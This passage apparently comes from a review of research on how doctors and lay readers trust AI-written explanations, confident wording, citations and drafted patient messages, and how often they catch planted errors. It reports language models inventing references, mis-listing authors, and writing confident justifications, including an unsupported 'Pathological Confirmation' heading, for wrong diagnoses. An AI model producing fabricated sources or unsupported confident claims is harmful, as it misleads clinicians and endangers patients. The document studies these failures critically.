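Spitzer and colleagues found a much better result for written explanations. They recruited 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, and gave each 20 cases from a series of diagnostic puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case included a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis.

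A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw text by GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first was the model's ordinary answer, a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification. The third was a chain of thought, a step-by-step explanation of how the findings led to one diagnosis.

| Format | Average length | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons accepted |
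|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with 189 words of reasoning as with a 63-word answer, which is evidence against the idea that more fluent text always leads to more overreliance. The ranked list contained slightly more prose and did far worse, so the amount of prose can't explain the difference.

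Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. In their printed example, a 59-year-old woman who had long been blind in one eye had a mass behind it and tumors in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 listed "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by lymphoma, inflammation, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma. The step-by-step text did name melanoma, but it headed one of its reasons "Pathological Confirmation", although the case included no pathology results. The case said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis.

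The data give little support to the researchers' view that step-by-step reasons helped because radiologists could check them and so notice mistakes. If radiologists were checking the reasons, they should have accepted fewer right diagnoses when the reasons were faulty. With the step-by-step text, they accepted 90.8% of right diagnoses that came with correct reasons and 94.0% of those that came with incorrect ones. Faulty reasons did seem to deter readers in the other two formats, where acceptance of right diagnoses fell by about 9 and 13 points. These percentages come from different cases, so none of the comparisons is clean, but they don't suggest that readers of the step-by-step text checked more carefully.

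The trial also included few wrong AI answers. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four of the 20 cases, and 23 radiologists saw that format, so 30.4% is 28 answers out of 92. The 30.6% for ordinary answers seems to come from only three cases. One unusually tempting mistake could greatly change either figure. Spitzer and colleagues also counted a radiologist as following the AI whenever her diagnosis matched it, although she might have made the same mistake alone.

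Part of the gain may come from GPT-4's better accuracy with the step-by-step instruction. It was right in 16 of 20 cases with that instruction and 15 with the ordinary one. The extra right answer could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five points without making them any better at judging advice, and the whole difference between the two formats was 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step format kept a significant advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the ordinary answer.

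Those percentages fit a set of eight cases. Radiologists with the ranked list usually followed GPT-4 when it was wrong, so for the percentages to be this high, it must have been right in all or almost all of them. The matched comparison therefore removes the advantage of step-by-step reasons when the advice is right, but provides no evidence about wrong advice.

The trial is also limited because no group saw only a diagnosis or a score. The ordinary answer in the eye case was three sentences of connected medical prose, with findings and a conclusion. The trial therefore compares short prose with long prose, and people who blame fluency for overreliance could argue that all three groups read fluent text.

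### Text against heat maps on chest X-rays

An older experiment did include a bare label. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read them but were not specialist radiologists. The AI gave each X-ray a label suggesting one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants decided whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with the label alone, 20 with the label and a heat map, 20 with the label and a written explanation, and 20 with all three.

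This experiment gave each person 24 wrong suggestions, which produced about 510 judgments of wrong advice for each format. The trial with radiologists had only 92 for step-by-step reasons. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the four formats made no significant difference. But when the AI was wrong, people given written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than people given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people given both.

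Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct, because an explanation can contain true observations and still support a false conclusion. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was comparatively accurate, people who saw the explanation were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw only the label. A correct description of a shadow at the base of the lung can make a wrong diagnosis of that shadow more believable, as with the irregular mole in the skin study.

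The explanations in this experiment were only about a line long. A small model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote them in the style radiologists use, including their usual hedges. Even so, participants ranked the text format highest and judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the researchers had set both to the same accuracy. Part of the danger may be that people overrate a system that gives written explanations, and so trust it even when it is wrong.

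Adding a heat map to the text seems to have reduced the problem. When right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers with poor ones, people given both text and a heat map did 6.3 points better than people given only the label and 7.1 points better than people given only text. This may be because readers can check whether the colored area is where the text says the disease is. However, *AI Consilium* points out that visual explanations didn't prevent the loss of accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with deliberately biased ratings.

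Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists trusted the AI more and felt more confident when it gave explanations like their own than when they used AI without explanations. More trust is an improvement only if accuracy also rises. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

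### Experiments in 2026 on explanations and reliance

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People who also saw a language model's explanation followed the prediction more often overall, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and their average accuracy didn't improve. Fewer people outperformed the AI with a persuasive explanation than with a neutral one or none, which suggests that the style of the explanation mattered as well as its presence.

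*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder result. Explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against reading these results as better judgment, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice. People may have agreed with the AI a little more in both cases.

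The clearest counterexample is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Each question asks people to reason about a short text, and the AI answered 60% of them correctly. People who also saw a written explanation by a language model answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for people who saw its answer with probabilities. The explanation group followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates of any group. The explanations helped people spot the AI's errors, but people still went wrong on more than half of the questions it got wrong.

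### Why the results differ

The cost-benefit account of explanations, which Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes, explains the LSAT result well, because a reader can compare each step of the reasoning with the question on the page. Spitzer's radiologists could also compare GPT-4's reasons with a case description on the screen, although it isn't clear that they did. The X-ray explanations were harder to check, because a doctor who doubts that there is fluid in the lung has to read the X-ray, which is the task she wanted help with. The lay people looking at moles could easily check that the shape was uneven, but this didn't help because they couldn't tell what it meant.

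How the explanations were produced may matter as much. In the skin and X-ray experiments, a model was given a diagnosis and wrote a justification for it. If the diagnosis was wrong, the model cited whatever real features could be made to fit. GPT-4's step-by-step text, by contrast, worked toward a diagnosis, and none of its wrong diagnoses came with a correct explanation. Kayser and colleagues had found that it was the fairly accurate explanations of wrong answers that misled people more than a bare label did. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasons never saw that combination, which could explain much of their resistance.

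The effect of written explanations also seems to depend on expertise. They clearly harmed lay people and did some harm to doctors and students who were not specialists in X-rays, but there is no sign that they made experienced radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice. These groups did different tasks with different software, so the pattern is only suggestive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise cites the skin study as evidence that deference depends on the user and the task. Wrong codes misled even very experienced mammogram readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so experience doesn't protect people from wrong advice in general, though it may protect them from the added persuasiveness of a written argument.

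Even that protection would depend on the kind of error. An expert notices when an explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. But a false sentence such as "Kidney function remained normal" conflicts only with the patient's own blood test, so even a kidney specialist would have to open the results to catch it.

Whether participants answered before seeing the AI's advice explains less of the disagreement. In the skin study, the physicians who seemed resistant to wrong advice had answered first, while the X-ray readers, who were misled, could see the AI's suggestion when they made their only judgment. But the radiologists who did well with step-by-step reasons didn't have to commit to a diagnosis first either.

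Both of the main trials also used old models. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, and Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, although their radiologists took part in late 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on cases like these, which favors written explanations. If the AI in the lay study were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did before, explanations would add about 4.2 points compared with a bare score, instead of 2.9. But people might respond differently, because they tend to check less when a system is usually right, and a better model may also write better arguments for the mistakes it still makes.

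## How confident wording, length and citations affect trust

The written explanations in the skin and X-ray experiments were longer than a bare score, gave reasons and, in the skin study, may also have had a confident tone. Other researchers have varied the wording, length or references of an answer separately, but nearly all their participants were members of the public, not clinicians.

### Wording that expresses certainty or doubt

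Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined two measurements, one of which was how often a model is wrong when it words an answer with certainty. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models, all from 2024, about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and instructed them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure".

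The study also measured how often people rely on confidently worded answers. Groups of 45 bilingual speakers were given hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. They saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, not the answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Averaged over four languages, they relied on 65% of the replies that opened with confident wording.

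Multiplying the two rates gives what Rathi and colleagues call the overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

If GPT-4o gives 1,000 confident answers in English, about 113 will be wrong. If people rely on 66.34% of those, they will accept about 75 wrong answers, or 7.47% of the total. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, would give 380 wrong answers, and at the same rate people would accept 252 of them.

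| Model and language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers that people relied on | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 11.26% | 66.34% | 7.47% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 14.85% | 78.91% | 11.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 37.98% | 66.34% | 25.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Japanese | 69.64% | 78.91% | 54.95% |

The calculation uses the same reliance rate for both models, so in English the risk is more than three times as high for the smaller model only because it makes more mistakes.

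The calculation also assumes that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. That had to be true in the geography task because nobody saw the answers, but a doctor reading a draft can sometimes recognize a false claim. A high reliance rate also isn't necessarily excessive. If 89% of GPT-4o's confident answers are right, someone who accepts two-thirds of them may be too cautious.

People relied even more on answers with no expression of confidence, such as "The answer is...", than on answers worded with certainty. They relied less on hedged answers. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models rarely expressed their confidence unless prompted. In a clinical draft, "Kidney function remained normal" is a plain statement of this kind. Removing words like "definitely" from drafts would do little to make doctors more careful, because readers already take a plain statement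 as a confident one.

### Longer answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the wording and length of answers from three language models. They asked 179 people how likely each answer was to be correct. A model's answer to a given question was the same in all nine versions, which began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and had a long explanation, a short one or none.

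The opening words had a strong effect on people's confidence. People were also more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in the bare nine-word versions.

Long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, readers rated the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% could easily be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 75% to 78%, so the models contained information about which answers were doubtful that their ordinary prose didn't include.

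Comparing the explanations with the bare versions can't separate the effect of length from the effect of giving reasons, because a nine-word answer is too short to include a reason. The long explanations may also have contained more reasons than the short ones. The experiment didn't include an explanation padded with words that added nothing, which would be the cleanest test of length.

Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions that the models often got wrong. The models' accuracy was between 50% and 63%, so readers' added confidence was usually misplaced. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same increase might bring a wary reader's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy. The trial of step-by-step reasons for radiologists suggests that longer text does not always increase reliance on wrong answers.

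### Why readers trust references they don't open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether references raise trust even when they are irrelevant. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT generated the answers, which came with zero, one or five references. For some participants, the references were web pages that a search engine had found for that answer. For others, they were random pages from those found for earlier participants' questions.

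Average trust was 7.73 without references, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first reference, and the difference between one and five was not significant. The effect was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

Ding and colleagues write that references raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, relevant references raised trust by 0.39 points. Random references raised it by 0.27 points less, and the remaining increase of 0.13 is small enough to be due to chance.

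Participants could see a reference's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had references, or just under 10%. Even this overstates how much they checked, because they could see an address without reading the page. People who looked gave lower ratings, perhaps because they were already doubtful. When they looked at random references, they trusted the answer no more than one without references.

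Ding and colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means not watching them. A reference lets readers watch an author by checking the source. This can reassure them, because an author who invites checking seems to have nothing to hide, and the more reassured readers are, the less likely they are to check. Their inference is often sound for a human author, who risks their reputation by inventing sources, but a language model has no such reason to be careful.

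Under the checking rule, a reference can therefore make a doctor either more or less likely to check a claim. Checking is quicker because she no longer has to search for a source, but she may also think such claims are wrong less often. If her estimate falls from one claim in twenty to one in a hundred, a check is worth only 1.6 minutes of her time, using the invented figures from earlier. She will then skip the check if finding the right passage in an article takes two minutes, but she will still do it if the link opens at the relevant sentence and the check takes half a minute. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) points out that readers of an ordinary citation may have to find which part of the source supports the claim, and that health professionals may not have time. It proposes showing the exact quotation next to the claim.

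Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI search answers to nine questions, with references for some participants. References raised trust, and people trusted answers with broken or invented links as much as answers with valid ones. People without a college degree responded more strongly than those with one.

References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about universal healthcare or how often adults need vaccines. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw the AI's answer without them. References may encourage some readers to look at the results more closely, but evidently not closely enough for invalid links to lower trust.

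### How often models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported the most recent large test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. They then searched four indexes for the title and could not find the paper named in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. The share was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

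These figures don't estimate how often a doctor will come across an invented reference. The 26 models included small ones that few hospitals would use, one of which invented 98.4% of its references, and none of the 26 could search the web. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself invented, so there may have been no well-known paper for a model to recall.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2% of responses, partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. When it did give one, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. Declining is sensible when a model can't identify a source, but only two of the 26 models did it often.

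Tests of consumer chatbots have found lower rates. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) were invented in answers to questions from orthopedic guidelines. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine AI models on surgical information. Five gave no invented references, but 34% of Grok 3's were invented. Two of the five were versions of Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers.

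Even references to real papers often contain mistakes. Topaz and colleagues found that when a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it nearly always gave the right journal and year but listed the authors correctly only about half the time. Typically the first author was correct and the others were made up, so a reader who glanced only at the first author, journal and year would not notice the error.

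### Real references that don't support the claim

A reference can also lead to a real article that doesn't support the sentence it follows. Checking for this takes longer than checking whether the article exists, because someone has to read it, so recent measurements are scarce. Topaz and colleagues didn't attempt it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes an earlier evaluation, SourceCheckup, in which sources with valid links did not always fully support the medical answers, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

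*Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that a third of the references GPT-5 gave on a postgraduate orthopedic examination were either invented or misrepresented their source. These faulty references accompanied right answers as well as wrong ones, so a doctor can't safely judge whether an answer is right by whether its references are sound.

Software designed around quotations can do better. *Evidotes* (2026) tested such a tool for people reading about health online and reports that 601 of 621 quotations matched or closely paraphrased their sources. But an accurate quotation may still not support the claim built on it. An evaluator examined 50 claims that the tool had put together from such quotations and found that the sources directly supported 43. Most of the other seven combined information from several sources.

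The same error could occur in a discharge summary that cites the patient's chart instead of an article. Suppose the sentence "Kidney function remained normal throughout the admission" linked to a blood test from the first day. The result would be normal, but it couldn't show that kidney function stayed normal afterwards. The doctor would have to notice the test's date to catch the error, and a working link might make her less likely to check.

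### Invented references in print and in court

Topaz and colleagues had earlier audited the reference lists of published biomedical papers and flagged thousands of references they suspected were invented. In one paper on surgery to reroute urine flow, 18 of the 30 references were to articles that did not exist. The audit shows that invented references can reach publication, though it can't identify the software that produced them.

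Many references in the audit had plausible titles and authors but identifiers that led to real, unrelated papers. In the later test, one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with an identifier for a paper on orthodontics. A reader who followed the identifier would find the mistake in seconds, but one who saw only the printed reference would have no reason to suspect it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which invented articles often had the names of real researchers. Recognizing a colleague's name may reassure a specialist.

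There is also some evidence that the people who could catch these references often don't check them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references from AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Among reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. Authors and reviewers may each be relying on the other to check the sources.

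The lawyers whose brief cited six non-existent cases could likewise have looked each one up before filing it. Ibrahim and colleagues take the incident as evidence that skilled professionals accept plausible output, especially when they lack the time to evaluate it. By that explanation, the time needed for checking matters as much as the prose. Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors were already common in peer-reviewed journals before language models, but an author can now cite a paper nobody wrote without meaning to deceive anyone.

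### Inaccurate medical answers that lay readers trusted

Medical answers can seem trustworthy without references. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from a health website and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. The researchers then showed 96 people without medical training a mixture of doctors' replies and more and less accurate AI answers, without telling them who had written each one.

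| Answer | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Judged valid | Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |

Participants rated only the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for trust and validity, and rated the less accurate ones about the same as the doctors'. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) therefore overstates the finding by adding "even when it's wrong". The participants also weren't patients, although the researchers asked them to imagine they were.

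Clarity might explain the ratings, since people found the AI's answers significantly easier to understand, and at least some of the doctors' replies were hurried and full of typos. But nobody tested whether correcting the doctors' spelling would have closed the gap in ratings. Length can't explain the ratings, because the doctors' replies were slightly longer on average, at 47 words, than either kind of AI answer.

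The label "low accuracy" is a bigger problem, because the physicians who assigned it knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who judged the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors', while physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been little worse than the doctors' replies. If so, lay readers were less mistaken in trusting them equally.

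In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labeled the answers as written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as written by a doctor alone. The label made no detectable difference to trust in the less accurate answers. A patient may therefore trust an AI-drafted message more if a doctor signs it than if the software sends it.

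### What hedging costs

Hedges lower people's trust in correct answers as well as wrong ones, which limits their use as a remedy for confident prose. When Steyvers and colleagues assigned "I am not sure" to answers regardless of whether they were right, people's confidence in the answers fell overall. A hospital that put a warning on every draft would also be expressing doubt regardless of accuracy.

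Li and Aral tested a visual form of hedging, using colors to mark how confident the AI was in each part of its answer. Some participants saw only orange, for low confidence, and others saw both orange and green, for low and high. Both versions reduced trust compared with unmarked text, including on the two health topics. Li and Aral conclude that disclosing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. But no participants saw only green, and trust fell less when green was included, so the orange passages may have caused the whole drop.

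Hedges are more useful when they appear mainly on doubtful answers. Suppose a model answers 100 clinical questions, gets five wrong, and hedges 20 answers, including four of the wrong ones. With the checking times and harms assumed earlier, checking a hedged answer takes three minutes and saves an expected 32. Checking one of the other 80 also takes three minutes but saves an expected two, so the doctor can reasonably skip them. Skipping them saves her four hours of checking, though she will miss the one error among them.

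If the hedges were unrelated to accuracy, the 20 hedged answers would contain only one error on average, and she would do just as well picking 20 at random. Rathi and colleagues found that the Llama models' wording had little or no relation to their accuracy. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed certainty.

To estimate what better hedging could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. No participant used a system that hedged consistently, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is right and stop reading unhedged answers critically.

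Replacing words with numbers wouldn't necessarily make people more careful. In the skin study, wrong diagnoses misled lay people even when they came with only a confidence score. None of the experiments on wording compared "I am sure" with a figure such as 95%, so they can't show which one people trust more.

### Whether doctors would respond in the same way

People rely most on wording, length and references when they have little other information to judge an answer by. Steyvers' participants scored 51% on the questions that GPT-3.5 answered, almost the same as the model. Across all the multiple-choice questions, participants who overruled a model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A doctor reviewing a summary has medical knowledge and the patient's chart, so the style of the text should influence her less if she uses them.

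In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described checking AI output by rereading it, asking the model further questions or consulting their gut feeling. One Dutch doctor recalled deciding that an answer was suitable because "It looks right." Others felt more secure after looking at which sources the AI had used and how reliable they were. A reputable source is a good sign, but it may not support the AI's answer. The interviews don't measure how often these checks miss errors, because the researchers recorded what doctors said about checking and didn't plant mistakes for them to find.

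## Whether clinicians catch errors in drafted documents

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues reported in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 messages like those patients send through a hospital's website. Each came with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it. The researchers had planted a significant error in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

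### Four errors in a simulated inbox

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general information about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the fourth error.

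At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft without changing anything. One physician corrected all four.

In a survey afterward, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had sent a faulty reply, since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one. Their answers are understandable, because a physician who misses an error has no reason to trust the software less, and the other 14 drafts had no planted error.

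These are the most direct figures on whether physicians catch errors in drafts, but they come from only 20 people. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could be from about 43% to 82%.

The simulation also had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so we can't tell how many of the errors the drafts caused. Some physicians might have overlooked the blood clot on their own, and anyone who hadn't heard about the change in vaccination advice would have given the old advice anyway.

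The four errors also differ in how well they fit the definition of overreliance, which requires that a reasonable check would have revealed the mistake. The ketoacidosis case fits well because the physician could have recognized the signs. The vaccination error fits only if she had reason to look up the current guidance.

The simulation also does not show that doctors missed errors because the text was in prose. Medical Economics lists automation bias, burnout and a tendency to see what one expects among the possible causes, and any of these could also affect a doctor reading a colleague's draft or a one-line suggestion.

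### Few drafts used, and nearly all of them edited

In hospitals that use such drafts to answer patients' messages, however, clinicians seem to start from a blank reply more often than from the draft. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, found seven studies of live use, all with GPT-4 drafts inside Epic's records software. In the three studies that measured this choice, clinicians started from the draft at most 20% of the time on average, although the average in one later reached 35.8%, after nurses had joined. In that study, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

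*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), a larger review, had similar findings. It covered 35 studies of drafted replies and reported low adoption in live pilots and a "near-universal need for clinician edits before sending".

Dutch-speaking clinicians used their drafts more often but kept little of the text. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all the replies contained more than a tenth of the draft's text.

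Physicians in the simulation had to deal with a draft for every message, whereas in live use they could ignore the drafts they disliked. Low use of drafts in live settings therefore mostly shows how often a draft seemed worth starting from. It doesn't establish that real doctors are careful or that the simulation exaggerated the danger.

In the study with the later rise, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent 2.6% almost unchanged. If both percentages are shares of all drafts, clinicians used 175 of every 1,000 drafts and sent 26 almost unchanged, or about one in seven of those they used. Low use limits how many patients a bad draft can reach, but we can't tell from these figures whether anyone checked the 26.

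The way clinicians choose drafts could make errors harder to catch. A doctor is more likely to start from a draft that agrees with what she already thinks. That would filter out errors she recognizes but leave those she would make herself and those on points where she has no opinion.

Drafts also don't seem to free up time for checking. Hu and colleagues found no significant change in how long clinicians took to reply, and clinicians in one study spent longer reading messages once drafts appeared. Many still felt the drafts reduced their workload.

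### Why counting edits doesn't measure error detection

Clinicians can edit a draft without finding its mistakes. In Biro's study, at least 13 physicians missed each planted error, but at most nine sent the draft containing it unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least four physicians, more than a third of those who edited it, changed something but left the error in.

In the invented pneumonia case, one doctor might cut two paragraphs from the discharge summary, reword the opening and add a friendlier closing line, but leave the incorrect sentence "Kidney function remained normal" unchanged. Another might correct only that sentence and the gabapentin dose. A hospital that counted changed words would rate the first doctor as the more careful reviewer, even though only the second corrected those errors.

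Some edits in live use do change the medical content, though. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print a draft that told a patient with norovirus to wait up to three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added some sympathy. Hu and colleagues describe another study in which physicians kept a draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. These clinicians evidently read for medical content, but it isn't known how closely they checked the sentences they kept.

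The most widely reported study of editing this year comes from Dartmouth College. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes it as an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 144,000 of those conversations to train models, and tested the models' drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. The 146,000 figure is correct, but it could be mistaken for the number of drafts that people reviewed.

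No clinician edited these drafts either. The researchers estimated the editing by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A language model went through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. This gives two numbers. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. They combine into a single score:

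score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if a draft covers 40% of what the clinician wanted to write but she would keep only 20% of the draft, the score is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.27. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 27% reduction in editing work. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26.

When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, so a competent colleague's reply would have needed about as much rewriting as the best model's. Much of clinicians' editing must therefore reflect differences in judgment and taste. This is a reason not to read heavy editing as a sign of bad drafts, and it isn't a sign of careful checking either.

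The score also doesn't reflect how serious an edit is. If a draft contains a wrong dose and an unnecessary "I hope this helps", and the clinician's own reply contains neither, both count as text to delete. A new model could score higher by dropping the pleasantries while making the same dosing errors.

A hospital that wants to know how many errors its staff catch would have to plant errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, or compare a sample of signed documents with the patients' charts. Edit counts are easier to collect because the software records them automatically, but they measure how convenient the drafts are rather than how many errors staff catch.

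### Dictated drafts and generated drafts

Doctors signed text made by machines long before language models could write it. They dictated their notes, speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and professional transcriptionists often corrected the result. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied the errors in these documents in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*.

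Errors in AI-generated text are harder to catch than speech recognition errors, possibly because a language model that makes an error about a patient's kidneys still writes a grammatical sentence. Speech recognition software often produces nonsense when it mishears. If it turns "the patient denies chest pain" into "the patient the nice chest pain", the reader stops at the broken sentence.

Errors in AI-drafted text may be harder to notice than speech-recognition errors because more of them leave a readable sentence, but this is a difference of degree. Speech software can also turn "fifteen" into "fifty", "hypotension" into "hypertension", or "no fracture" into "fracture" by dropping a word. The sentence still reads well after any of these errors, and each could hurt a patient. To measure the difference, researchers would have to sort the errors in both kinds of document by whether they leave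 a readable sentence, then count how many of each kind reviewers catch.

A doctor who dictates has already decided what to say, and this difference may matter more than grammar. If she has seen that the creatinine is 2.4 and the page says 0.4, she can recognize the error from memory. A transcriptionist can check the text against the recording. A doctor who opens a generated summary may have neither a memory of the correct value nor a recording. In the pneumonia case, nobody had the correct value in mind while producing the sentence.

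If this reasoning is right, generated drafts would remain harder to check than dictated ones even if the model wrote clumsily. A doctor would probably also catch more errors in a draft about a patient she has just examined than in a summary of a hospital stay that took place mostly during other clinicians' shifts. Both predictions are inferences that would be easy to test.

### Errors that leave nothing on the page

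Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the draft contains no wrong sentence for the reviewer to question. Two of the four errors in Biro's study were at least partly omissions, since the drafts failed to mention the blood clot and the ketoacidosis. The advice about stomach viruses might have been correct for a child who had one.

Patient Care gives a similar example from the Dartmouth study. A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she still felt nauseated. The AI's draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could agree with everything in the draft and still not think of that question.

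Seegmiller and colleagues measured how often replies contained different kinds of content. The table compares clinicians with three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The last column shows the same models after the researchers gave them a short description of each kind of content.

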